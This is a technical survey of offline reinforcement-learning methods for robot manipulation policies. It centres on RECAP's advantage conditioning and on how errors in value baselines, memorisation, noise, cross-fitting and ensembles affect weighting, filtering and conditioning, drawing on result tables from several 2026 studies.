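The method in the π*0.6 paper is RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). Its reward is −1 per step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large penalty at the end of a failed one, with no discount. RECAP divides values by the length of the task's longest episode so that they lie between −1 and 0 for both short and long tasks.

The value network predicts probabilities for 201 bins of return from camera images and the instruction. On a task whose longest episode lasts 200 seconds, neighbouring bins are one second apart. The network trains by cross-entropy on the bin that contains the observed return. Predicting a distribution lets it represent a situation that usually ends in either quick success or failure, though RECAP uses only the average.

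These are Monte Carlo values, with no bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a learned Q-function would be better in principle, but they found the simpler estimate highly reliable. When fine-tuning for a task, they compute the advantage over 50 steps, which is one second on their robots:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

Pre-training uses the whole remaining return minus V(s), which is noisier but needs only one run of the value network per example.

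The training loop has five steps:

1. Train the value network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then train the policy on the same data with advantage labels.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, marking every action positive.
3. Run the policy on real robots. A person marks each episode as a success or failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
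4. Fine-tune the value network on all the data for the task and compute new labels.
5. Fine-tune the policy with those labels, and return to step 3.

The label is a line of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", placed just before the actions in the training sequence. The program omits it 30% of the time. Step 2 is plain cloning of all the target-task demonstrations, good and bad, which the team found worked slightly better than using estimated labels at that stage. Steps 4 and 5 restart from the pre-trained networks in each round to avoid gradual drift.

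### Where the threshold sits

According to the π*0.6 paper's appendix, the team chose each task's threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data was positive in pre-training. In fine-tuning, about 40% of the robot's own attempts were positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, only about 10% were positive. The main text puts the threshold at the "30% percentile" of predicted values, which could suggest the opposite proportion, with 70% of examples positive.

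If advantages are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 40% average 0.97 and the top 70% only 0.50. Among later implementations, χ0 labels the top 30% positive, while *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) labels the top 70% positive in its version of RECAP. A poor result for that version may be partly due to its much weaker selection.

### Marking every human correction positive

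RECAP gives actions from human takeovers a positive label, whatever the value network estimates. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always make good corrections. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections don't improve subtle qualities such as speed.

The two positions are compatible if corrections mainly teach the robot to recover from serious mistakes. Someone who slowly regrasps a slipping cup still demonstrates a recovery that the robot's own attempts may never contain. But the slow movements also get the positive label, so the conditioned policy learns some of that slowness. In the espresso task, 429 of the 843 episodes collected on the robots included corrections, so this could affect a substantial part of the data.

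The rule matters only where the value network would have given a correction a negative label. In some of those cases the network is wrong, perhaps because its training data contains few recoveries from that situation, and in others the correction really is poor. The paper's main experiments don't separate the two. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of robots that learn from shared experience, takes a less drastic approach. Its program skips the first moments of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or make abrupt adjustments.

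### RECAP's results and the comparison with AWR

The team tested the method on two-armed robots that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. Adding the robots' own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and on the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the harder laundry task, which the team measured on button-up shirts. One policy made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

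Progress across rounds was uneven. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised completions per hour by 50%. On box assembly, where each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, completions per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

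Amin and colleagues also compared conditioning with AWR and PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on T-shirts and shorts. All three trained on the same data, some of which RECAP's policies had collected. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower and completed fewer items per hour. PPO was stable only when each update was very small, and it also fell well short of RECAP.

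This is direct evidence for conditioning over weighting on a real robot, but it comes from the developer's own test on one task. The starting models also differed, because RECAP's was pre-trained with advantage labels and AWR's was not. The team had also tightened the threshold to 10% specifically for this task to obtain faster policies, so the fairest comparison would be with AWR at a similarly selective temperature.

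### RECAP in the fleet study

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, another team reports a less favourable result for RECAP. On a phone-packaging task that takes two to three minutes, a RECAP baseline succeeded in 75.0% of 120 trials, compared with 79.2% for the policy it started from. The study's own method, with 96 robots collecting data, reached 98.3%.

The drop from 79.2% to 75.0% is only five trials, which chance could easily explain. Across all five tasks in the study, the RECAP baseline averaged about 86%, up from 81% before training, so it usually helped a little. The baseline also had only one round of improvement, and Physical Intelligence's own box-assembly policy had also become slower after one round. The baseline started from π0, an older model, without the large-scale pre-training on labelled data that RECAP normally includes.

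The study's own method, FERT, challenges the argument that a policy needs to imitate poor actions to benefit from them. FERT imitates only successful attempts. When an attempt fails, it takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, finds the most similar stretches in successful attempts and samples those more often. With 16 robots, this reached 86.7% on phone packaging, while sampling successes uniformly reached 64.2%, well below the starting policy. Failures can therefore guide training without a value network, by changing which good actions the policy imitates most often. But FERT needs enough successes to sample from, and with only eight robots it made the policy worse on two tasks.

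### Filtering, weighting and conditioning with the same values

In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine compared the three approaches on 26 simulated manipulation tasks, using the same IQL value estimates and flow-matching policies. Scripts pursuing random goals produced the data for the first set of tasks, while near-expert programs produced data for the second set that was meant to statistically resemble human demonstrations.

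The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten training runs. Conditioning means giving the policy the numerical advantage as an input. CFGRL uses yes-or-no labels with guidance, Advantage Guidance is Zhou and Levine's own method, and EDP maximises Q directly while staying close to the data.

| Tasks | Filtering | Weighting | Conditioning | CFGRL | Advantage Guidance | EDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
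| One cube (random goals) | 75.7 | 87.9 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 94.9 | 99.0 |
| Two cubes (random goals) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Scene (random goals) | 89.9 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| Puzzle (random goals) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 79.3 | 63.8 |
| One block (demonstrations) | 75.1 | 61.6 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 95.9 | 79.5 |
| Two blocks (demonstrations) | 55.4 | 35.4 | 61.8 | 76.5 | 91.4 | 84.0 |
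| Chamber (demonstrations) | 48.7 | 39.5 | 46.3 | 61.8 | 73.3 | 54.6 |

Plain conditioning beat weighting in all seven groups, although both nearly always failed on two cubes and the puzzle. On the demonstration data, conditioning averaged 56.0% over the six tasks, with no clear lead over filtering at 55.3%, while weighting averaged 41.9%. Weighting's temperature needed a wider search, though, because in all four groups with random-goal data the best setting was at one end of the range that Zhou and Levine tried.

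CFGRL with w = 1 would be the filtered policy, so the gap between those two columns is roughly what stronger guidance adds. On the demonstration data, stronger guidance raised the average from 55.3% to 69.4%, with w between 5 and 15. These values of w are far above the range that Physical Intelligence recommends for real robots, where aggressive movements have drawbacks that a simulated success rate may not reflect.

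### Policies that ignore the label

Zhou and Levine found that plain conditioning underperforms because the advantage input has little effect on the policy. Replacing the true advantages with random ones barely changed the direction of the training updates. Switching the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random starting noise did. Success hardly changed when they requested higher advantages or replaced the policy with a larger transformer.

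The cause is the same shortage of comparisons that affects weighting. With only one recorded action per situation, the network can predict that action without using the label, and it has no examples of how the action should change with the label.

With numerical labels, a policy conditioned on an advantage of 2 learns to produce actions worth 2, so even an action worth 3 is a mismatch. Conditioning on a very high advantage can take the policy outside its training data, which made success fall sharply on the demonstration tasks. A yes-or-no label avoids these problems because "positive" covers everything above the threshold, but it doesn't distinguish good actions from excellent ones.

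Advantage Guidance makes three changes. First, a separate network learns plain cloning, and the conditioned network learns only a correction to it, so the correction has to depend on the label. Second, the program samples seven extra actions from the cloned policy in each situation and uses the value network to label them, which supplies the missing comparisons. Third, at run time the robot follows the cloned policy plus the difference between a high and a low request:

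$$v = v_{\text{clone}} + w\,\big[v_\theta(y_+) - v_\theta(y_-)\big]$$

Suppose the label y equals the advantage A plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The log-probability of y is then −(y − A)²/2σ² plus a constant. Subtracting the log-probability of the low request y₋ from that of the high request y₊ cancels the A² terms and leaves A(y₊ − y₋)/σ², plus terms that don't depend on the action. The policy therefore favours higher advantages without limit instead of aiming for a particular advantage. It has the same target as advantage weighting, μ(a|s) exp(A/β), with β = σ²/(w(y₊ − y₋)). However, the formula is a poor guide to practical settings, since σ = 0, where the formula gives β = 0, also works well.

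In exchange, the method relies on Q-values for actions that aren't in the recorded data. These actions are sampled from a policy cloned from the data, so they should usually be close to recorded ones, but an overestimated Q-value can still mislead the policy being trained. Zhou and Levine left the effect of noisy advantage estimates to future work and tested the method only in simulation.

### ALIGN: better labels and a stronger connection

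Wang and colleagues address the same weakness on real robots. For each of two tasks, stacking three bowls and hanging a key on a hook, they trained on 200 demonstrations that ended in success, 100 of them clean and 100 in which the operator deliberately failed once or twice before recovering.

Their method, ALIGN, replaces RECAP's value estimates and threshold with a classifier that outputs the positive or negative label directly from two frames. The classifier learns from 400 separate clean demonstrations, where a pair is positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first. It then labels the policy's data by comparing frames 50 apart. ALIGN uses the label to rescale features in every layer of the action-generating network, instead of adding text to the instruction.

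The table gives success rates in percent over 30 trials per policy.

| Training | Label enters as | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, clean demonstrations only | – | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Cloning, all demonstrations | – | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| RECAP-style labels | text | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| χ0-style labels | text | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| ALIGN's labels | text | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| ALIGN's labels | rescaled features | 90.0 | 56.7 |

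The full method succeeds in ten more trials than the strongest baseline on bowls and seven more on the key. The 95% intervals barely separate on bowls (74–97% against 39–73%) and overlap on the key (39–73% against 19–51%). The smaller differences in the table are even less certain, and Wang and colleagues say the results don't establish separate benefits from the two changes.

They also checked the labels against human annotations using F1, a score that combines the share of positive labels that were right with the share of good frames that were labeled positive. ALIGN's classifier scored 87.5% on bowls and 89.9% on the key, compared with 82.5% and 88.5% for the RECAP-style labels. Annotators marked only the 20 frames after each retry and the 30 after each failure as bad, so good frames were common enough that labeling every frame good would probably have scored higher than any of the estimators.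 F1 also did not predict success well. On the key task, the χ0-style labels had the lowest F1 but gave a better policy than the RECAP-style labels.

The case for rescaling features is stronger on these robots than it may be elsewhere. In a separate test with three tasks, a policy given only text instructions never hung the key or unscrewed a bottle cap. Supplying the task's identity through rescaled features raised success on those tasks to 50.0% and 73.3%, respectively. Text evidently had little influence on this policy after fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, trained its model on text labels from the start, with far more data. Rescaling also doesn't guarantee that the advantage will affect a policy's behavior. In Zhou and Levine's tests, the plain conditioned policies received the advantage through every layer, but it had little effect on what they did.

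Another experiment, on opening a wardrobe door, directly compares conditioning with filtering. Over 50 trials, cloning all the demonstrations succeeded 34% of the time. Removing the 5.7% of frames that ALIGN's classifier labelled negative raised this to 76%, and ALIGN itself reached 86%. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying a small number of bad frames, and the difference between filtering and ALIGN is only five trials. ALIGN's successful attempts were also faster, averaging 43.2 seconds against 50.5 with filtering. This resembles the speed difference between RECAP and AWR on laundry.

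Wang and colleagues list several limits. The classifier works only for the task it was trained on, and its labels measure progress over time, with no separate measure of action quality. It is never trained on labelled mistakes, and it can't rank a clumsy recovery below a clean movement if both make progress. Dividing the labels into three or four classes lowered success on both tasks.

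## What a poor value baseline does to the policy

Exponential weights, filters and advantage labels all depend on V(s), which a network has to estimate on a real robot. Some errors in that estimate do almost no harm, but others cancel the effect of the weighting or make the policy prefer bad actions.

### Errors that change the balance between situations

Suppose Q(s,a) is correct but the network returns V(s) + b(s), where b(s) is its error in situation s. The estimated advantage is then A(s,a) − b(s), and the weight is:

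$$\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a) - b(s)}{\beta}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{b(s)}{\beta}\right)\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

As with CRR's rising baseline, every weight in that situation changes by the same factor, so the ranking within the situation stays the same. However, this changes how much each situation counts in training. If b is the same in every situation, only the overall scale of the weights changes.

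In an example with β = 1, two situations each have one action with advantage +1 and one with advantage −1. The network overestimates V by 1.5 in the first situation and underestimates it by 1.5 in the second.

| Situation and action | Correct weight | Estimated advantage | Weight used | Filter at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, good action | 2.72 | −0.5 | 0.61 | drops it |
| First, bad action | 0.37 | −2.5 | 0.08 | drops it |
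| Second, good action | 2.72 | +2.5 | 12.18 | keeps it |
| Second, bad action | 0.37 | +0.5 | 1.65 | keeps it |

The second situation now has 95% of the total weight, and its bad action has more weight than the first situation's good one. With exponential weights, a network flexible enough to fit both situations separately would still choose the good action 88% of the time in each. The filter does worse, because it leaves no data to learn from in the first situation and reduces to plain cloning in the second, and a larger policy network can't fix either problem.

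Robot data rarely contains two actions for the same situation, so the protection is weaker than it looks. Suppose the first situation contains only the good action and the second only the bad one, and the policy network can't tell the two apart. Correct weights would give a policy that takes the good action 88% of the time, but the errors above reduce that to 27%.

A value baseline can distort the advantages when the value network learns to identify the operator. If a skilled operator's recordings share a background, the network may learn that this background predicts success and raise V throughout those recordings. The advantage then compares each operator's actions with that operator's own average, so the skilled operator's good actions no longer stand out.

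A baseline can also be accurate but too low for its purpose. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots with human interventions, uses data that includes clumsy teleoperation, failed attempts and the awkward moments just after a person takes over. A value network that averages over these can set V far below what the best recovery from the same situation would achieve. *ROVE* therefore raises the baseline with an expectile loss like IQL's, but applies the loss directly to bootstrapped returns, so lucky outcomes also raise the baseline.

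### Random errors and the effective sample size

Now suppose each estimated advantage contains its own Gaussian error ε, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Like luck in the recorded outcomes, these errors cancel in an average of advantages but not in an average of exponential weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}\right] = \exp\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

If all the true advantages are equal, every example should count the same. The noise instead leaves an effective sample size, as a fraction of the dataset, of:

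$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{\exp(\sigma^2/\beta^2)}{\exp(2\sigma^2/\beta^2)} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}\right)$$

Both results depend only on the ratio of the noise to the temperature.

| σ/β | Mean weight multiplied by | Effective sample size (% of dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 78 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 37 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.01 |

With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio σ/β is 2, and 100,000 time steps carry as much information as about 1,800 equally weighted ones. Halving the temperature β to make the policy more selective would raise the ratio to 4 and leave almost no information.

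With unlimited data, this kind of noise wouldn't bias the policy, because it inflates the average weight of good and bad actions by the same factor. In practice, neighbouring frames tend to share errors, so the errors don't average out within a recording. Their size also varies between situations. At β = 0.5, a situation where σ is 1 gets about 6.8 times as much weight as an otherwise identical one where σ is 0.2. Training would therefore concentrate on the situations where the value network is least accurate.

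Noise also makes weighting look more successful than it is. Suppose true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, with β again at 0.5. In the weighted data, the average estimated advantage is 2.5, but the average true advantage is only 0.5. The other 2.0 comes from giving more weight to overestimated samples, so a high average estimated advantage after weighting does not show that the weights are good.

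Noise affects a filter differently. With advantages of +1 and −1 and noise of σ = 1, the filter keeps the good action 84% of the time and the bad one 16%, so 16% of the actions the policy learns from are bad.

### When the value network memorises its data

A dataset of 200 demonstrations may contain tens of thousands of frames but only 200 outcomes. A large network can identify each episode by details such as an object's position or a shadow, and so memorise its outcome. In the crooked-nut example, before the operator has done anything, such a network would give V = 1 in the nine recordings where the nut later seats and V = 0 in the other eleven.

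Let R_t be the return recorded from step t. If the network has memorised it, V(s_t) = R_t, and the Monte Carlo advantage R_t − V(s_t) is zero for every action. Estimating the advantage over n steps, as RECAP does, doesn't help:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t) = (R_t - R_{t+n}) + R_{t+n} - R_t = 0$$

If the value network fits the training returns exactly, every advantage is zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1. Advantage weighting then becomes plain behavior cloning on the whole dataset, including the failures. The value network's training loss doesn't reveal this problem because it stays low throughout.

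In practice, the fit always leaves small errors, which usually have little effect on exponential weights. But a method that labels the top 30% of advantages positive still labels 30% of the frames positive, so the errors determine which ones. Methods that rescale advantages to a standard range have the same problem because rescaling enlarges the errors until they look like real differences.

Partial memorisation is probably more common than full memorisation. Suppose the network's output is a weighted average of the memorised return, with weight m, and the correct value, with weight 1 − m. Every Monte Carlo advantage is then multiplied by 1 − m, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from β to β/(1 − m). At m = 0.8, setting β = 0.1 has the effect of β = 0.5. The resulting policy would resemble one trained by behaviour cloning, and the training curves would not show the cause.

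Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, used a chess task in which a small robot arm moves a king from one named square to another. They first trained a value network with 3 billion parameters for two passes over the data, but it memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones.

### Cross-fitting

The standard protection is to score each recording with a network that never saw it:

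1. Divide the episodes into groups. All frames of an episode go in the same group, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
2. For each group, train a value network on all the other groups.
3. Use that network to compute the advantages for the group it didn't see.
4. Combine the advantages and train one policy on the whole dataset.

The network can't have memorized the outcome of an episode it wasn't trained on, so it has to predict the outcome from what is visible. Using five groups instead of two lets each network train on 80% of the data rather than half, but it means training five networks instead of two.

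Cross-fitting introduces a small complication, because separately trained networks can differ in the general level of their value estimates. This is the error b again, now varying between groups of episodes. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this error by using the same network for both ends of each 20-step advantage, so that a constant offset cancels. It also keeps the scored episodes out of preprocessing and model selection, which could otherwise leak information about outcomes. It labels the best 30% of action sequences in each task positive and, as in RECAP, trains the policy on both labels.

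On two physical tasks, organising objects and pouring, the full system succeeded in 85.7% and 92.0% of trials, compared with 80.0% and 84.7% for a control. The control also used quality labels but lacked one of the system's targets for predicting future images, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of cross-fitting. Zhao and colleagues point out that cross-fitting prevents a network from fitting the episode it scores, but doesn't remove bias or compensate for sparse data. For example, if only one operator recovered from a dropped nut, the network that scores that recording was trained without any examples of a recovery.

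### The chess-robot study

Kripner and Straka tested cross-fitting in simulation. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert that imitates human hesitation, errors and retries. The resulting policy succeeded in about a third of its attempts. They recorded 1,000 of those attempts and trained new policies on both the demonstrations and the attempts.

After the first value network failed, a smaller one with 500 million parameters replaced it. The new network was trained for a single pass and monitored on held-out attempts. One version of advantage conditioning used this network to label all the data. Another trained two of these networks, and each labelled the half of the episodes it wasn't trained on. A third used no value network and labelled every frame of a success positive and every frame of a failure negative. The table gives success rates over 1,000 trials after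 the same number of training updates.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Cloning, demonstrations only | 29.9 |
| Cloning, demonstrations and successful attempts | 32.9 |
| Conditioning, one value network | 30.0 |
| Conditioning, cross-fitted value networks | 31.3 |
| Conditioning, success or failure of the episode | 29.8 |

The 95% interval on each rate is about three points either way, so none of these methods measurably improved on cloning. Cross-fitting's lead over the single network is 13 trials in 1,000. With twice as many updates, the conditioned policies reached 29% to 32%, compared with 32% for cloning.

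The label did affect the policies. The version trained on episode outcomes succeeded 30% of the time when asked for positive actions, 26% with no label and 24% when asked for negative ones. Asking for positive actions helped only enough to make up for having trained on failures.

Part of the reason may be lenient labeling. Kripner and Straka set the threshold so that about 70% of all frames exceeded it, and they marked every demonstration frame positive. As a result, 48% of the frames in failed attempts also counted as positive. The value estimates were also coarse. On held-out episodes, the network's error was about 14 seconds overall and 7 seconds on successes, while each advantage measured progress over one second. These advantages can be useful only if the errors in value estimates one second apart nearly cancel.

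Kripner and Straka also replaced RECAP's human corrections with a program that took over when failure was imminent. Conditioning on those corrected attempts raised success to 35% on the harder set of starting positions but lowered it from 50% to 46% on the easier set. They left out RECAP's pre-training on advantage labels, studied one task, and trained each policy once. The experiment also tests labels rather than exponential weights. Still, it suggests that fixing memorisation doesn't guarantee a better policy.

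### SimPT: cross-fitting with smoothing

A second test found a benefit. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SimPT*, built a simulator that produces corrections automatically. When a policy fails, the program returns to a saved moment in the attempt and lets a motion planner finish the task from there. They used it to compare four ways of improving a π0.5 policy that had first trained on 50 demonstrations per task:

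- **HG-DAgger** clones the expert's corrective actions.
- **RECAP** conditions on advantage labels from a value network.
- **DPO+SFT** trains on pairs made of a failed continuation and its correction, raising the probability of the correction relative to the failure, and adds ordinary cloning.
- **FlowPRO** uses the same kind of pairs but limits how far training can push the two apart.

The table gives average success rates in percent over seven simulated tasks, with 1,400 trials per policy type. The program saved a moment at each stage of the task in one dataset and every 50 steps in the other.

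| Training | Saved at task stages | Saved every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 67.29 | 67.29 |
| HG-DAgger | 82.14 | 80.21 |
| RECAP | 76.50 | 66.64 |
| FlowPRO | 71.86 | 76.07 |
| DPO+SFT | 63.14 | 62.64 |

Cloning the corrections, which needs no value network, worked best with both datasets. RECAP's results depended heavily on how the program had collected the data. It beat FlowPRO on the first dataset, but on the second it scored more than nine points below FlowPRO and no better than the starting policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that RECAP's value network overfits when there are few recordings, and that frame-to-frame fluctuations in its predictions make the labels unreliable.

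They therefore changed RECAP in two ways. They compute the values with five-fold cross-fitting, then smooth each episode's sequence of values with a low-pass filter that removes most variation faster than one cycle per second. The filter introduces no delay, which is possible because the whole recording is available in advance.

Smoothing removes rapid flicker, which doesn't cancel when one value is subtracted from another 50 steps away. If errors were independent between frames, the filter would cut their standard deviation to about a quarter. In the earlier table, that takes σ/β from 2 to 0.5 and the effective sample size from 1.8% to 78%. Errors in neighbouring video frames are rarely independent, so the real benefit is smaller. The filter also spreads out sudden changes that matter, such as an object slipping.

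With both changes, success on the seven tasks rose from 76.50% to 79.36%. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.36 to 5.36 points, which accounts for variation between starting positions but not between training runs. Five tasks improved, and two got worse by one and two points. Simple cloning of the corrections still did better, at 82.14%.

On a real robot, the team compared both versions on inserting an Ethernet cable into a computer, using 1,672 recordings. Standard RECAP succeeded in 18 of 25 scenarios, and the modified version succeeded in those 18 plus six more. If the two policies were equally good, there would be about a 3% chance that all six scenarios where their results differed would favor the same one. The comparison covers only one task, with one trained policy of each kind.

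Wang and colleagues always combined the two changes when they measured success, so these results don't show how much each contributed. Their only separate evidence is a plot of the values in one recovery recording. The standard network's value rises before the gripper has closed on the object, as if it were already certain that the grasp would work. The cross-fitted value rises mainly while the gripper closes, and the filter then smooths that curve.

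The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kripner and Straka had already reduced memorisation with a smaller network and shorter training before they added cross-fitting, so cross-fitting had less memorisation left to reduce. On the chess task, labels made without a value network also did about as well, which suggests that value errors weren't the main obstacle there.

### Caps and bounded weights

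A cap on the weights limits the damage from noise. With σ/β = 2 and equal true advantages, AWR's cap of 20 raises the effective sample size from 1.8% to about 29%. But the 7% of examples that reach the cap still hold 37% of the total weight, and they reach it only because the network overestimated their advantages.

A cap on the weights can also erase a ranking that would otherwise survive a baseline error. In the two-situation example, if V were too low by 4 instead of 1.5, the uncapped weights would be 148 and 20.1. The cap would reduce both to 20, so the policy would copy the demonstrations in that situation without favoring the better action.

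Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, avoid this by rescaling the advantages in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In AWLS, as in MARWIL, a larger β makes the weights sharper. At their setting of 3, weights run from 1 to about 20. They prove that a batch of n examples then has an effective sample size of at least:

$$\frac{4nR}{(1+R)^2}, \qquad R = e^{3} \approx 20.1$$

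For a batch of 256 examples, the effective sample size is at least 46, however bad the value estimates are. This bound only limits how unevenly the weight is spread. If one advantage in the batch is wrongly estimated at 100 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, all the other examples get weights between 1 and 1.06, and the training step is close to behavior cloning.

### Ensembles

Another safeguard uses disagreement between networks. *STEAM* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks on expert demonstrations to predict how much time separates two frames, with episodes rescaled to a common length. Reversed pairs count as negative progress, which provides examples that resemble failure without any failed recordings. An action's advantage is the predicted progress over a fixed number of frames minus the progress expected in that time. The final score is the lowest that any network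 gives.

Taking the minimum subtracts more where the networks disagree. If five networks make independent errors with standard deviation σ, their lowest estimate is on average about 1.2σ below the truth. The score changes little on familiar frames, where σ is small, but drops on frames unlike any demonstration, where σ is large, so the policy is less likely to learn from those frames. Some good but unusual actions also score badly. Taking the minimum doesn't reveal an error that all the networks share, which is a real possibility when they have the same architecture and training data.

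Liu and colleagues checked their advantage scores before training any policy. Summing the scores over each episode correctly classified 93.3% of 60 episodes (30 successes and 30 failures), compared with 88.3% for the best of four alternatives. In 20 episodes where a person took over from a failing policy, a frame from well after the takeover scored higher than one from before it 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the best alternative. On four two-armed tasks, including towel folding and restocking drinks, policies trained with these scores averaged 83.5% success, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative.

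Those comparisons replace the whole estimator, so they don't isolate the effect of taking the minimum. The STEAM networks also benefit from never having trained on the policy attempts and human corrections they score, much as in cross-fitting. However, they did train on the expert demonstrations they score. A network that had memorised a demonstration would give every frame the same advantage, set only by the episode's length, and so couldn't identify a stall within the episode. Liu and colleagues choose the top share of frames separately for demonstrations and for other data, so the difference in score levels between the two groups doesn't determine the labels.

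For learned Q-values, the benefit of more networks depends on the algorithm. Cetin and colleagues increased the number of value networks from two to five and subtracted a multiple of the networks' average disagreement from their average estimate. Taking the minimum of two networks is a special case of this rule. With large policy networks, AWAC's total rose from 355.9 to 367.3, but IQL's rose only from 373.0 to 373.6, plausibly because IQL never evaluates actions outside the dataset.

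### Checking whether the values rank behaviour correctly

A held-out test can catch a useless value network, but passing one doesn't guarantee a better policy. Four seconds into unseen attempts, before the grasp, Kripner and Straka's smaller value network gave a higher value to an eventual success than to an eventual failure 85% of the time, yet the policies didn't improve. Telling good episodes from bad ones is easier than judging individual seconds. Label accuracy was also a poor guide to success in the ALIGN experiments.

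Tang and colleagues tested the ranking of individual actions. Their method, advantage-weighted latent steering (AWLS), freezes a cloned policy that turns random noise into an action in one step. A small network learns to shift the noise so that the policy reproduces high-advantage actions more closely. IQL estimates the advantages from a reward given only for success.

The test used equal numbers of clean simulated demonstrations and demonstrations with noise added to the expert's actions. The value networks were trained without labels distinguishing the two. On four tasks, a clean action had a higher advantage than a noisy one 85% to 92% of the time and received 2.1 to 2.6 times the weight on average.

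This result doesn't show that the networks can distinguish good actions from bad ones within an episode. The clean expert nearly always succeeded, while the disturbed one succeeded in only 14% to 19% of attempts. Scoring every action just by whether its episode succeeded would therefore separate the two groups about 90% of the time.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the advantages contain useful information by shuffling them among the examples in clean demonstrations. Shuffling keeps the same set of weights but breaks their connection to the actions. Success averaged 55.3% with shuffled advantages, 55.9% with equal weights and 62.2% with the real advantages. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the gap is only suggestive, but other studies could easily adopt this control.

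They also tried the advantages without rescaling, and success was roughly 37% to 49% at every sharpness tested, below the cloned policy's 55.2%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to weights concentrated on a few examples, but that can't be the whole explanation at their mildest setting, β = 1. With a reward of at most 1, correct advantages lie between −1 and 1, so no weight could be more than 7.4 times another, which is less than the factor of 20 that their rescaled version allows. Perhaps the estimated values were far outside the possible range.

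On five real tasks with 70 human demonstrations each, AWLS succeeded in 65 of 100 trials, compared with 45 for the cloned policy it started from. Two methods that maximise Q succeeded in 50 and 51. Tang and colleagues found that only the gain over cloning was statistically significant.

The team tested the advantages more strictly on one of those tasks, inserting a tube. They reviewed every step of the 70 demonstrations by hand and marked detours, hesitation and jerky movements. They then measured how often the marked steps fell in the lower half of their own episode's advantages, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The share was 71.3% for hesitation and 64.0% for detours, but only 50.7% for jerky movements. A discounted reward penalises hesitation and detours because they delay success. A jerky movement that causes no delay doesn't change the return, so the advantages wouldn't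 reflect it even with a perfect value network.

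## Judging demonstrations that carry no reward

All the value estimates so far started from some reward, even if only a success label or a progress score. Many robot datasets have neither, and often nobody has ranked the recordings either. Without a reward there is no return, so V(s) and the advantage are undefined. A method then has to estimate quality another way, such as by comparing each recording with a few trusted ones, comparing operators with one another, or using the camera images that follow each action. None of these produces an advantage, and they fail in different ways.

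### A classifier in place of a reward

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, start from a small set E of trusted demonstrations and a much larger unlabelled set U, which may contain good, poor and irrelevant behaviour. Their method, ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning), trains a network R(s) to tell the two sets apart from single observations. Its output lies between 0 and 1, and it minimises:

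$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim E}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim U}[-\log(1 - R(s))]$$

ORIL then treats R(s) as the reward for every recorded step and trains CRR, with its binary filter, on all the data.

This loss counts every unlabelled frame as bad, including frames from recordings as good as the trusted ones. The correction for this comes from a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. It assumes that a fraction η of the unlabelled set is good and resembles E, and that the rest is bad. The average loss over U is then η times the loss on good frames plus (1 − η) times the loss on bad ones. Nobody has labelled the bad frames, but subtraction gives their share:

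$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[-\log(1-R)] = \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log(1-R)]$$

Adding η times the loss on trusted frames, −log R, gives the corrected loss. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when R(s) = ηp_E(s)/p_U(s), capped at 1, where p_E(s) and p_U(s) measure how common frame s is in the trusted and unlabelled sets. If η is right, this R(s) is the probability that an unlabelled frame s comes from good behaviour.

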